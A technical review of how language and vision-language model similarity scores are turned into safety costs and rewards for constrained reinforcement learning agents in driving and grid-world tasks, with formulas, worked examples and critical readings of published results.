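### Which moment the score describes

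A score computed from the current frame is the same for every available action. If a car can steer left into a barrier or right along the road, the picture taken before it steers is the same in both cases, and so is the risk score. The score can indicate that the situation is dangerous, but not which action is better.

Such a score can still work in training, because different actions lead to different next frames. If the frame after steering left scores 0.5 higher than the frame after steering right, a discount factor of 0.99 makes this a difference of 0.495 one step earlier. PPO-Lagrangian's estimates of future cost can then attribute the difference to the steering. The problem is more serious for a system that has to reject a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

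Tetteh and Fleming score the frame rendered after each action, so the score reflects the action's immediate result. Lou and colleagues' descriptor can do something similar by including the action in the sentence. With Tetteh and Fleming's approach, the agent has to take the action before it can be scored, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so on a real car.

A world model is a neural network that predicts how the observation will change after a given series of actions, which makes it possible to look further ahead without acting. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen world model to predict the consequences of a proposed plan and a small trained network to rate the risk at each stage. If no stage exceeds a risk threshold, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the program searches for the most similar plan that passes the same test.

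The share of runs with a violation fell from 21.5% to 2.3% in a two-room navigation task, from 84.5% to 37.8% with a robot arm and from 50.0% to 8.6% in a maze. The baseline was the same controller without a risk check, so these figures don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of checking at all. The method also uses no written rule, because its risk network learned from violations that the simulator labelled. Using a written rule instead would require turning the predicted representation into an image or training a network to compare it with text.

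### Imagined futures in VLM-SAFE

Qu and colleagues apply language to the predicted future, but they use a prompted model instead of cosine similarity. They first collect driving data from trained agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. They then give each front-camera image, along with the car's speed in words, to Qwen-VL-8B, a vision-language model that generates text. The model is prompted to check for a blocked view, list the vehicles and people, and give a safety score α from 0 to 1. The prompt includes reference points, such as 0.7 for ordinary city traffic and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the car's lane.

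A world model then learns to predict the next observations together with the reward, the cost and α. Its input is a 128-by-128 bird's-eye view, so it has to learn to predict from that view a score that Qwen-VL gave to the view through the windscreen. Training uses imagined runs of 16 steps and no longer needs the vision-language model, which saves a great deal of computation compared with querying that model at every step.

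The predicted α determines how strongly the policy learns from each state. Each action gets the weight

w = (ε + (1 − ε)α(s)) × exp(βA(s, a))

where A is the advantage in reward, β sets how much the advantage matters, and ε is a small minimum that keeps learning from stopping altogether. With ε = 0.1, a state with α = 0.9 has a factor of 0.91 in front of the exponential, and a state with α = 0.2 has a factor of 0.28. The policy thus pursues reward less strongly in dangerous states.

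The factor depends on the state but not on the action, so it cancels in the ratio of the weights of two actions in the same state, which is exp(β(A₁ − A₂)) for any α. Every action in a state therefore still gets the same score, even when the method imagines the future. The score can make the policy learn cautiously, but a separate cost has to discourage the dangerous action. The programmer writes that cost by hand, combining collisions, time to collision, distance to other objects and lane departures, and so still supplies much of the knowledge about hazards.

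Qu and colleagues compare the full method with a version that keeps the world model and the cost constraint but omits α. Higher driving scores are better, and the last column gives the share of routes the full method completed.

| Task | Cost without α | Cost with α | Driving score without α | Driving score with α | Routes completed with α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes | 21.59 | 18.75 | 283 | 272 | 20% |
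| Lane merge | 2.64 | 2.48 | 79 | 147 | 26% |
| Left turn | 3.81 | 1.76 | 215 | 232 | 52% |
| Navigation | 46.39 | 42.12 | 603 | 492 | 1% |
| Right turn | 3.67 | 2.78 | 61 | 113 | 19% |
| Roundabout | 4.09 | 3.65 | 104 | 110 | 8% |

With α, cost falls in every task, by between 6% and 54%. The largest reductions are in the two turning tasks, where the results also vary a lot. Without α, the left-turn cost averages 3.81 with a spread of 3.23. In both turning tasks, the original world-model agent, which has neither the cost constraint nor α, has a slightly lower cost than the full method, so α mainly undoes an increase that came with the constraint. In the four-lane and navigation tasks, the cost stays well above the limit of 10.

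The comparison supports using α, but no version scores recorded frames, so it doesn't show that scoring imagined futures is better. The low completion rates are another reason for caution. On four lanes, an older offline method called Conservative Q-Learning completed 59% of routes with a cost of 24.35, while VLM-SAFE completed 20% with a cost of 18.75.

Qwen-VL's safety scores fall as the simulator's cost rises, but they can stay high when the cost exceeds 0.9, which usually means a collision has happened or is about to. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to recognise accidents and the shortage of crashes in the data. Some of the collisions also came from behind, outside the camera's view.

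Their correction caps α at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost is above 0.9. They call 0.4 the "danger" level, but in their prompt it stands for a yellow light or a car ahead braking hard. A crash frame can therefore have the same score as a yellow light. The correction also relies on the hand-written cost in the cases where an independent safety score would be most valuable.

### Scoring every frame or every fourth

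Templates are cheap to score because the program can store the embedding of each distinct sentence and reuse it. Camera frames are rarely identical, so each one needs a new pass through the image encoder. To save time, Tetteh and Fleming often score every fourth frame and use the stored value for the three steps in between. They give these average training times for a million steps on a single GPU:

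| Environment | Frames scored | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne L2 | Every frame | 19.2 hours | 23.1–23.4 hours |
| FormulaOne L2 | Every fourth | 19.2 hours | 20.5 hours |
| MetaDrive Hard | Every fourth | 4.7 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Bullet | Every fourth | 1.7 hours | 7.7 hours |

The runs used a mixture of GPU models, so the times are approximate. On FormulaOne, scoring every fourth frame cuts the extra time from over 20% to 6.5%. On Bullet, even with this saving, training takes 4.5 times as long as it does without CLIP. Encoding 250,000 frames at 7 milliseconds each accounts for only about half an hour of the extra six hours. Most of the extra time probably goes into rendering, which Bullet doesn't need when the agent trains without CLIP, so it is worth timing the renderer before looking for a faster encoder.

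Skipping frames makes the score slightly out of date. FormulaOne runs at 25 steps per second, so a stored value is at most 0.12 seconds old. This delay hardly matters when an agent slowly approaches a barrier, but it matters for brief violations. If an agent touches lava for a single step at a random moment, the program misses it three times out of four. Otherwise, it counts the violation on four steps. The average count is still correct, but counts for individual episodes are less reliable, and the program assigns some of the cost to actions taken after the violation.

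Tetteh and Fleming's program resets the stored scores to zero at the start of each episode. When it scores every fourth frame, the first three steps therefore have a danger score of 0. On their rescaled measure, a 0 corresponds to a cosine of −1, far below the usual 0.25. Three steps barely affect the average over a 1,000-step episode, but they would distort the average over a short one. Scoring the first frame after each reset avoids the problem but requires scoring one extra image per episode.

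## Turning similarity into a cost

PPO-Lagrangian needs one cost per step, in the same units as the budget. A raw cosine doesn't work as this cost because it is rarely zero even when the agent is safe, and its typical size depends on the encoder and the wording. Most methods that compare sentences apply a threshold to the cosine. CLIP's cosines for frames are low and vary little, so methods that use images usually compare each frame with several captions first.

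### A threshold on the cosine

Lou and colleagues' method predicts a cost of 1 if the cosine similarity between the rule and the observation exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. T is 0.4 on the grid and 0.55 in SafetyGoal.

The cosine itself would make a poor cost. In the grid example, which uses invented embeddings, "The agent is on grass" had a cosine of 0.36 with the lava rule, so 300 harmless steps on grass would add up to 108. Four steps on lava, at 0.96 each, would add up to less than 4. An agent trained on these sums would lower its total more by ending the episode early than by staying off the lava. With the threshold, each step on grass has a cost of 0 and each step on lava has a cost of 1, so a budget of 1 allows roughly one violation per episode.

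The threshold uses only which side of T the cosine falls on. Scores of 0.41 and 0.96 get the same cost, while 0.39 and 0.41 get different ones. Using a single T for all 20 rules also works only if their cosines are on the same scale. Suppose "do not swim" has a cosine of 0.38 with "the agent is in water", and "keep off the lava" has one of 0.42 with "the agent is on grass". Any T low enough to penalise the agent for being in water also penalises it for being on grass, so each rule needs its own threshold.

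### False alarms and the budget

Lou and colleagues report a precision of 89.8% and a recall of 98.0%. Precision depends on how often the agent breaks the rule, and training is supposed to make violations rare, so the reported precision may not hold as training proceeds.

In an illustrative episode of 300 steps, the agent breaks the rule on 15. With a recall of 98%, the score flags 14.7 of these violations on average. With a precision of 89.8%, it flags 14.7/0.898 ≈ 16.4 steps in total, so about 1.7 are false alarms. The other 285 steps are safe, so the false-alarm rate is 1.7/285, or about 0.6%. The table keeps this rate and the recall fixed while the agent improves.

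| Real violations | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Predicted cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.7 | 1.7 | 16.4 | 89.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | – |

After a tenfold improvement in safety, more than half of the predicted cost is spurious. A perfectly safe agent still has a predicted cost of about 1.8. If the budget is 1, the multiplier keeps rising even though the agent has nothing left to correct, and the reward counts for less and less.

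In general, for an episode of N steps with v violations, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the expected predicted cost is

r v + f (N − v) = f N + (r − f) v

so keeping it within a budget d is the same as requiring

v ≤ (d − f N) / (r − f)

With fixed error rates, training on predicted costs therefore amounts to training on true costs with a different budget. Tetteh and Fleming prove a similar result for a score that is added to the true cost. In the example, a budget of 1 gives a negative limit on v, which no policy can meet. To allow one real violation, the designer would have to set the budget to about 2.7.

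The error rates can change, however, as the agent learns to avoid the observations that trigger false alarms. If grass is wrongly scored as lava, the agent can bring its predicted cost down to zero by taking longer detours around both. Lou and colleagues suggest that this caution explains why their agent sometimes broke the rules less often than agents trained on true costs. They give the example of walking along the edge of a cliff, which is risky but not forbidden.

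If the designer raises the budget to 2.7 to make room for false alarms and the agent then learns to avoid them, the corrected budget becomes too loose and allows 2.8 real violations. If the false alarms come from something unavoidable, such as bare floor, the agent can reduce them only by finishing sooner. It can do that on the grid, where the episode ends once the agent has all three objects, but not in SafetyGoal, where an episode always lasts 1,000 steps. The designer should therefore find out which observations cause the false alarms before changing the budget.

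### Choosing the threshold without true costs

Lou and colleagues say that their method needs no true cost at any stage of training or evaluation. This is true of the training loop, which uses only predicted costs. But T is a hyperparameter that the designer fixes in advance, and its value differs between the two environments. If a designer trains agents with several thresholds and keeps the agent with the fewest real violations, the result depends on the true cost. Measuring precision and recall also requires a record of the real violations.

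One can choose T without using the simulator's cost. The most direct way is to write some pairs of rules and observations, have a person mark which ones are violations, and place T between the highest cosine among the permitted pairs and the lowest among the violations. If the two ranges overlap, no threshold will separate them, and rewording the sentences is better than picking a compromise. The person's marks are still ground truth, but they concern sentences and take minutes to produce.

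One could also set T from unlabelled scores by running a random policy, collecting the cosines and choosing T so that, for example, the top 5% count as violations. This replaces labels with a guess about how often a random policy breaks the rule. If it actually breaks the rule on 20% of steps, the score misses at least three-quarters of the violations. A visible gap between low and high cosines would be a better guide than a fixed percentage, but the gap may separate two kinds of scenery instead of safe and unsafe steps.

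The contrastive loss sets targets of 0 and 1 only for pairs of rules, so those targets don't by themselves justify a threshold of 0.5 for comparing an observation with a rule.

The claim that the method needs no true cost is therefore reasonable if it means that nobody has to write a function that labels every step. The method still needs some knowledge of what counts as a violation. Designers who report how many labelled examples they used to choose T give readers a fairer idea of how much work the method saves.

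### Correcting a single sentence with a baseline

For images, the simplest score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the frame and one sentence. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this score as a reward, for example with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". The paper also proposed a correction that applies equally to a sentence describing a danger. The correction requires a second sentence, the baseline, that describes the ordinary scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot".

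Let v, g and b be the embeddings of the frame, the goal sentence and the baseline, all scaled to length 1. The corrected score is

R = 1 − ½ |α proj(v) + (1 − α) v − g|²

where proj(v) is the point closest to v on the straight line through b and g, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine, because |v − g|² = 2 − 2 v · g.

Splitting v into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it shows what the correction does:

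R = 1 − ½ [(1 − p)² |g − b|² + (1 − α)² q²]

Here q is the distance from v to the line, and p is the frame's position along it, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal. Raising α reduces the influence of q. That distance covers whatever the two sentences don't distinguish, such as the background, and also much of the gap between image and text embeddings. At α = 1 only the position remains:

p = ½ + (v · g − v · b) / (2 (1 − b · g))

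So the full correction depends on the frame only through the difference between two cosines. A frame equally similar to both sentences is exactly halfway, whatever the size of the cosines.

Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1, since the line between two sentences may not capture everything that matters. They compared the scores with human labels of which frames showed the robot kneeling, using the distance

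D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels. It is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. The baseline reduced this distance for encoders of every size, most of all for the smaller ones. The same check would suit a danger score, because it requires labelled frames but no trained agent and no simulator cost.

The humanoid did not need the correction to succeed. With the plain cosine, it performed five of eight poses in 100% of the rated episodes and "hands on hips" in 64%, but it never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rendering and encoder size both mattered. Success at kneeling rose from 36% to 91% when the researchers gave the scene more realistic textures, and to 100% when they also moved the camera. Agents learned to kneel with ViT-bigG-14, the largest public CLIP model at the time, but had a 0% success rate with three smaller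 models, including ViT-L/14.

That last result is a reason for caution about safety scores based on ViT-B/32, which is even smaller than ViT-L/14. It isn't conclusive, because recognising a pose is a different task from recognising an imminent collision, but there is little reason to expect collisions to be easier to recognise.

### A safe caption against a danger caption

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, compare each frame with one caption for safe driving and one for danger:

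R = α cos(v, safe) − β cos(v, danger)

The weights α and β add up to 1, and both are 0.5 in the experiments. The safe caption is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the danger caption is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The phrase "no car accidents" is an odd choice for a safe caption because CLIP handles negation poorly.

The program limits R to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescales it to between 0 and 1. These limits were chosen by trial and error, and they suggest that ordinary frames are often closer to the collision caption than to the safe one. Zero, where the two similarities are equal, is therefore not a natural boundary between safety and danger.

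The rescaled value then sets a target speed. Suppose a frame has a cosine of 0.22 with the safe caption and 0.25 with the danger caption. R is −0.015, the rescaled value is 0.5, and the target is half the car's maximum speed. If R is −0.03 or lower, the target is zero. VLM-RL multiplies the reward for matching the target speed by three hand-written terms, for staying near the centre of the lane, pointing along the road and holding a steady position. It has no cost or budget, so the danger caption affects the agent only through this reward.

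Huang and colleagues trained agents in one of CARLA's towns among 20 other vehicles, then tested them on ten fixed routes. Their comparison includes LORD, whose reward for each frame is 1 minus the frame's similarity to a caption describing danger, and LORD-Speed, which adds a reward for speed. ChatScene uses a hand-written reward, and Revolve uses reward code that a language model wrote with human feedback. The results are averages over three training runs.

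| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Routes completed successfully | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with baseline correction | 0.20 | 0% | 0.003 |
| Danger caption only (LORD) | 0.17 | 0% | 0.02 |
| Danger caption and speed (LORD-Speed) | 18.9 | 67% | 2.80 |
| Hand-written (ChatScene, same learning algorithm) | 17.7 | 73% | 1.18 |
| Code from a language model (Revolve) | 18.4 | 83% | 1.53 |
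| Both captions and vehicle state (VLM-RL) | 19.3 | 93% | 0.02 |

The agents trained on similarity alone hardly moved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "safe driving" being a vaguer goal than, for example, putting a carrot in a bowl. The scale of the score may also contribute. If the cosine with the danger caption stays near 0.25, LORD gives a reward of about 0.75 on every step wherever the car is. A collision ends the episode and stops those rewards, so staying parked is close to optimal. Using a raw cosine as a cost instead encourages short episodes, as described above.

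VLM-RL did best, but it is unclear from the comparison how much the safe caption contributed, because LORD-Speed, the closest competitor in design, also lacks the terms for lane position, heading and steadiness. The paper's headline figures compare VLM-RL with two different competitors. The 10.5% reduction in collision rate matches the comparison with Revolve (from 0.76 to 0.68), and the 104.6% increase in completed routes matches the comparison with LORD-Speed (from 2.15 to 4.4 per episode). Both figures come from the end of training, when 68% of VLM-RL's episodes still contained a collision. These episodes could run for 3 kilometres, so the agent had far more opportunities to crash than one that stood still.

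Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem that maximising R leads to the desired behaviour and away from the undesired one. The theorem assumes that the embeddings accurately capture what the frames and captions mean, which is itself in doubt.

### What the margin cancels and what remains

A caption bank replaces the two captions with two groups. The margin is the mean cosine with the safe captions minus the mean cosine with the danger captions:

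m = mean over safe captions of (v · tᵢ) − mean over danger captions of (v · tᵢ)

All of Tetteh and Fleming's captions describe a car, and most of them mention a racecar or a track. Their embeddings therefore have a large part in common, which cancels just as it does when the program compares two single captions. Write each caption as tᵢ = t̄ + δᵢ, where t̄ is the average of all the captions and δᵢ is the remainder. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes v · t̄:

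m = v · (δ̄₊ − δ̄₋)

where δ̄₊ and δ̄₋ are the average remainders of the safe and danger captions.

The shared term v · t̄ cancels only if the two groups have equal weights. In Huang and colleagues' formula, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would leave 0.4 × v · t̄ in the score, so the agent would get a higher reward for frames that look more like the shared scene. The groups can differ in size as long as the program averages within each group. If it summed instead, the larger group's extra copies of t̄ would remain.

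Only the difference between the two groups' remainders separates safe from dangerous, and it can be small. With Tetteh and Fleming's captions and ViT-B/32, the two group averages have a cosine of 0.962, so the vector between them is only about 0.28 times as long as either average. If the two groups had almost the same meaning, the margin would consist mostly of accidental differences in wording.

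The cancellation also removes only a fixed vector from the captions, and it cannot stop the frames from changing in several ways at once. In an invented example, a car begins to turn away from the track. Its similarity to the safe captions falls from 0.27 to 0.24, and its similarity to the danger captions falls from 0.25 to 0.23. The margin drops from 0.02 to 0.01, which looks like rising danger even though the frame has become less similar to the danger captions. A falling margin should therefore always be read together with the two averages that produced it.

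In Tetteh and Fleming's September paper, the two averages also go into training separately, rescaled so that a cosine of 0.25 becomes 0.625. The safe score feeds a reward bonus, and the danger score feeds the multiplier update. The common part, v · t̄, does not cancel in either score, so the danger score can rise simply because the frame looks more like a racetrack. One variant they tested instead applies a softmax, which turns the similarities to all the captions into shares that add up to 1. The softmax cancels the common part, because v · t̄ multiplies every caption's share by the same factor before normalisation.

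### The confidence gate

Tetteh and Fleming use the margin for a different purpose, to decide how much weight the reward bonus should get. Their confidence gate is

κ = |2σ(s(m − c)) − 1|

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, c is the margin at which confidence is zero and s controls how quickly confidence grows on either side. The default values are s = 100 and c = 0. The large s compensates for margins that are only a few hundredths.

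The absolute value removes the sign. For a margin of +0.02, σ(2) is 0.88 and the gate is 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76. For a margin of −0.02, σ(−2) is 0.12, the expression inside the bars is −0.76, and the gate is again 0.76. The last column of the table shows a score that keeps the direction, 1 − σ(s(m − c)).

| Margin | Frame is closer to | Gate κ | Score that keeps the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | Danger captions | 0.96 | 0.98 |
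| −0.02 | Danger captions | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0 | Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| +0.02 | Safe captions | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| +0.04 | Safe captions | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The gate thus measures how strongly the two groups differ, and Tetteh and Fleming point out that it is not a probability of safety. If it were used as a cost, it would penalise clearly safe frames as much as clearly dangerous ones.

Even as a weight, κ causes a milder version of this problem. The bonus is 0.1 × κ × the safe score, and the safe score hardly varies. A frame with safe and danger cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 gets a bonus of 0.1 × 0.76 × 0.625 ≈ 0.048. If the cosines are swapped, the safe score is 0.615 and the bonus is 0.047. If both cosines are 0.24, the frame gets no bonus. The agent therefore has an incentive to seek frames that clearly match one group, but almost none to prefer the safe group.

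How much this matters depends on where the margins lie. On FormulaOne, from the driver's position, the margin is positive on 99% of steps, so the gate nearly always increases with the margin. On MetaDrive Hard, the median weight was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the gate let most of the bonus through on typical frames.

Tetteh and Fleming also describe a calibration that needs no labels. A random policy drives for a while, the program records 500 margins, and the gate's two constants follow from their distribution:

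c = median of the margins

s = (1 / IQR) × ln((1 + κ*) / (1 − κ*))

IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, and κ* is the confidence that a margin one IQR from the median should get. The second formula comes from setting m − c equal to the IQR in the gate's definition and solving for s. With κ* = 0.5, the logarithm is ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

Suppose the random policy's margins have a median of 0.03 and an IQR of 0.02. Then c is 0.03 and s is about 55. Margins of 0.01 and 0.05 both give a confidence of 0.5. A margin of 0.03 gives 0, while the default gate would give 0.91. Calibration spreads the weights out, which helps if the default gate is nearly always open. But it also moves the fold, the point where the gate touches zero, from the edge of the data to the middle. Half of the random policy's frames are now on each side of the fold, and an unusually low margin counts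 as much as an unusually high one.

The median also doesn't show where danger begins. It corresponds to a crash if the random policy spends most of its time against a barrier, and to an empty track if the policy barely leaves the starting line. In the second case, a trained agent that drives further will produce frames unlike any of the 500. For a cost, one could apply the same calibration to the version that keeps the direction, but a person would still need to label a few frames to set the zero point.

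### Asking a generative model for the answer

Instead of converting a cosine similarity into a cost, one can ask a generative model whether the agent has broken a rule. In Lou and colleagues' test on the longpath grid, the similarity score gave better results than asking GPT-4, and asking GPT-3.5 produced the lowest reward and the highest cost of all the methods compared.

This result is surprising for a question as easy as whether an agent standing on lava breaks a rule against lava, but the test used old models and only one set of prompts. Expense is a weak objection on the grid, because the program could ask about each of the 80 pairs of rule and sentence once and store the answers. A person could then read and correct them, which is easier with yes-or-no answers than with cosines.

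Questions about images are harder. Tetteh and Fleming put their captions to Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative model that accepts images, in the form "Does this image show …?". They did not let it write an answer. They took the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word and computed

P(yes) = σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no)

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no combine the model's scores for the different spellings of each word. This gives a graded value that can replace the cosine in the margin. It rose before contact for the danger captions, but less reliably than the similarity from the CLIP model ViT-L/14, so a generative model was not automatically the better detector. The full bank takes eight queries per frame. The gate's constants would also need changing, because two probabilities can easily differ by 0.5, and with s = 100 the gate would then be almost exactly 1.

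The more recent *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the risk of a household robot's next action from a picture. For instance, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is not. A score based only on the picture could not tell the two apart. The test set has 329 real scenes, balanced between risky and harmless cases. None of the eleven open models reached 50% accuracy on the yes-or-no question, including one with 235 billion parameters, which named the specific hazard correctly in only 27% of cases.

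Training on the task helped. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 15,100 pairs of images and actions, and report that these were competitive with GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro while raising far fewer false alarms. A cost with a small budget requires a low false-alarm rate. However, the fine-tuning required thousands of labelled examples, and the models check a robot's plans, which is less demanding than supplying a cost for a million training steps.

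A language model can also write the cost function once instead of judging every step. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives a model a description of the rule and the observation format, and asks for a Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The prompt asks the model to be "a little more conservative" and to count situations close to a violation as unsafe. This deliberately produces false alarms near the boundary, which can serve as warnings but use up the budget just as accidental ones do.

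For agents with access to numerical state, this approach avoids several weaknesses of similarity. Code can express "unless" and "not" exactly, and a person can read the function before training starts. But a wrong function makes the same mistake in every episode, and code cannot measure a distance that the observation doesn't contain. The requested function receives only one observation at a time, so it can check whether the agent is on lava now, but not whether the agent visited water first, unless the observation records where the agent has been.

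## Rules about counts, distance and order

Suppose the rule is "do not touch lava more than three times". The text-based observation is "the agent is on lava" at both the first touch and the fourth, so both have the same cosine similarity to the rule and get the same predicted cost. A threshold applied to one step at a time must therefore flag either every touch, which bans lava completely, or none, which removes the rule. "No lava after grass" has the same problem, because lava is forbidden only if the agent was on grass earlier.

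Such rules require some memory of the episode, though often very little:

| Rule | What the program has to remember |
|---|---|
| Do not touch lava more than three times | The number of lava touches so far |
| No lava after grass | Whether the agent has touched grass |
| You have 20 health points; lava takes 3 and grass takes 2 | The number of points left |
| Stay at least two steps away from water | Nothing, if the observation includes the distance |

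Distance rules don't need memory, but they are still hard to check with cosine similarity. "The agent is one step from the water" and "the agent is three steps from the water" differ only in the distance, so they probably have similar cosines with the rule, although only the first describes a violation.

A programmer could write a counter or a flag for each rule, but that is most of the work of writing a cost function. The two methods described next use examples to learn what to remember.

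### The rule types in HazardWorld

Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld with three types of rule. A budgetary rule limits how many times the agent may enter a terrain, as in "You can get in lava, but only once". A relational rule sets a minimum distance, as in "Always stay 1 step away from lava". A sequential rule makes a terrain dangerous after some event, as in "Water will trigger grass to become dangerous".

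Each crowdworker saw a picture of the grid and the name of the dangerous terrain, along with a limit, a distance or the terrain that triggers the danger. They then wrote an instruction for a friend. A keyword search and a student removed off-topic or unclear answers. The whole collection cost about $1,500. It also includes 2,381 rules for a simulated robot that has to avoid puddles, vases, pillars, buttons and moving cubes.

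Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the rules to test the agent on wordings it never saw in training. They also changed the task. On the grid, picking up the key earns a reward of 3 during training but loses 3 during evaluation, so the agent has to learn new behaviour while applying what it learned about rules.

Budgetary rules fit the constrained decision process well because they state the budget. A rule that allows touching lava "up to five times" becomes a cost of 1 per touch and a budget of 5. However, the budget limits only the average number of touches per episode, so an agent that touches lava ten times in every second episode and never in the others stays within the budget but breaks the written rule in half of its episodes.

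### POLCO's map of forbidden cells

Yang and colleagues' method, Policy Optimization with Language Constraints (POLCO), uses two networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes the rule text and the 7-by-7 area of the grid the agent can see. It produces a mask with a 1 in every cell it classifies as forbidden and a 0 in every other cell. It also produces an allowance ĥ, the number of times the agent may enter forbidden cells. For sequential rules, the interpreter includes an LSTM that processes earlier observations, so the mask can change during an episode. For example, the grass cells can switch from 0 to 1 once the agent has stepped on water.

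The program then makes a second mask that shows how much of the allowance is left:

B(i, j) = (violations so far) − ĥ if cell (i, j) contains the hazard, and 0 otherwise

With an allowance of 3, lava cells have the value −3 at the start of the episode, −1 after two touches and 1 after four. The second network, the policy, takes the agent's view, both masks and the allowance as input. The policy therefore receives different input for the first and fourth touches, even though the tiles are identical.

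Later papers disagree about whether this method needs true costs. Lou and colleagues say in their abstract that earlier methods often require them, but in their discussion of related work that POLCO did not. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *From Text to Trajectory* that earlier methods typically need a manually designed cost function for each rule.

Yang and colleagues train POLCO in two stages. In the first, a random policy explores the grid. The interpreter learns to predict the correct mask for each observation, which comes from the true cost specification and the violations in the policy's trajectories. It also learns the allowance from the true limit by minimising the squared error (h − ĥ)². In the second stage, the policy trains on costs from the finished interpreter, without the true cost. POLCO therefore needs true costs to train its interpreter but not its policy. Yang and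 colleagues list training the interpreter without explicit labels as future work.

The paper reports that POLCO achieves up to 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations than existing approaches. The main baseline combines encodings of the text and the observation and trains a single network on both, without masks. POLCO can also follow several rules at once by adding their masks, although its policy trained with only one rule per episode. In an ablation that used the correct masks and allowances, excess cost was 67% higher when the policy didn't receive the mask of forbidden cells. The full model's excess cost was close to zero, so this percentage describes a small absolute difference. The paper gives no error bars.

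Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, adapted HazardWorld for language models and found three faults in the original code. For relational rules, the code counts a violation only when the agent steps onto the hazard, so minimum distances of one and two steps have the same effect. For rules such as "do not visit the lava before visiting the water", the lava remains forbidden after the agent has visited the water. Finally, the same random seed doesn't reproduce the same scenario.

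Cui and colleagues advise caution with earlier results for the affected sequential rules. The same caution applies to the relational results if they came from this code, because it never records a violation when an agent merely gets too close to the water. Good scores would then show only that the agent avoids the hazard itself, whether or not it keeps the required distance.

### Matching a trajectory to the rules it breaks

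Dong and colleagues' method, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), returns to embeddings and cosine similarity. It compares the rule with everything the agent has done so far in the episode instead of with one observation.

Two small networks encode the observation and the action at each step, and the program joins the results into one vector per step. A causal transformer, a network whose output at each step can depend on earlier steps but not on later ones, turns these vectors into embeddings H₁, H₂, …, H_T. The embedding H_t summarises the trajectory up to step t. BERT encodes the rule text as a vector L of the same length. The similarity at step t is

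sim_t = e^α cos(H_t, L)

where α is a number that the model learns, so e^α sets the scale.

Every trajectory in the training data ends at the step where it first breaks the rule it is paired with. Training uses batches of 194 such pairs. For each trajectory τ, a softmax turns its similarities to all the rules y₁, …, y_N in the batch into shares:

p_i = exp(sim_T(τ, y_i)) / Σⱼ exp(sim_T(τ, yⱼ))

The labels q_i are 1 for the rules that the trajectory breaks and 0 for the others. There can be several 1s, because a trajectory that breaks "after stepping on water, do not touch lava" also breaks "do not touch lava". The same calculation in the other direction gives each rule's shares over the trajectories. The contrastive loss is

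L_MC = ½ [KL(p, softmax(q)) for rules given a trajectory + KL(p, softmax(q)) for trajectories given a rule]

averaged over the batch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are and is zero when they are equal.

Because the labels also go through a softmax, this loss is smallest when a matching pair's similarity is exactly 1 higher than a mismatched pair's. If e^α were 10, the cosines would differ by 0.1. A larger difference increases the loss, so minimizing the contrastive loss alone separates matching from mismatched pairs only modestly.

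It also uses only the final embedding of each trajectory, so it doesn't teach the model when the violation happens. A within-trajectory loss does that. It applies a softmax over the steps of one trajectory:

p_t = exp(sim_t) / Σₖ exp(simₖ)

L_WT = −(1/T) [Σ_{t<T} log(1 − p_t) + log p_T]

The loss falls as similarity concentrates on the last step, where the violation occurs. In a four-step trajectory with equal similarities, each p_t is 0.25 and the loss is 0.56. If the last similarity is 2 and the others are 0, p_T is 0.71, the other shares are 0.10 each, and the loss is 0.16.

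The method can separate the fourth touch from the third even though both produce the same observation. The transformer can use the earlier steps, so H_t can differ. Training pulls the embedding at the fourth touch towards the rule and pushes the embeddings at the first three away from it.

### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

With these two losses, the model could produce a cost of 1 at the violation and 0 before it. A cost assignment component adds smaller costs on the steps that lead up to the violation. It first predicts a total cost from the embedding of the rule:

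Ĉ = σ(F_e(L))

where F_e is a trained layer and the logistic function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. It then weights each step's embedding by its similarity to the rule and predicts a cost for that step with a second trained layer, F_c:

H*_t = σ(sim_t) H_t

ĉ_t = σ(F_c(H*_t, L))

The third loss requires the costs before the violation to add up to the predicted total:

L_CA = (Σ_{t<T} ĉ_t − Ĉ)²

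This loss adjusts only the two layers and leaves the encoders unchanged. The full model minimises L_MC + L_WT + L_CA.

If the third loss reached zero, the early costs on a training trajectory would add up to less than 1, so the violation itself would still outweigh them combined. Over 199 steps, they would average less than about 0.005 per step.

However, the loss only makes two predictions agree. Neither Ĉ nor any ĉ_t has a label, so equal tiny costs on every step would satisfy the formula just as well as high costs on risky steps. Any useful pattern must come from the embeddings that the layers receive.

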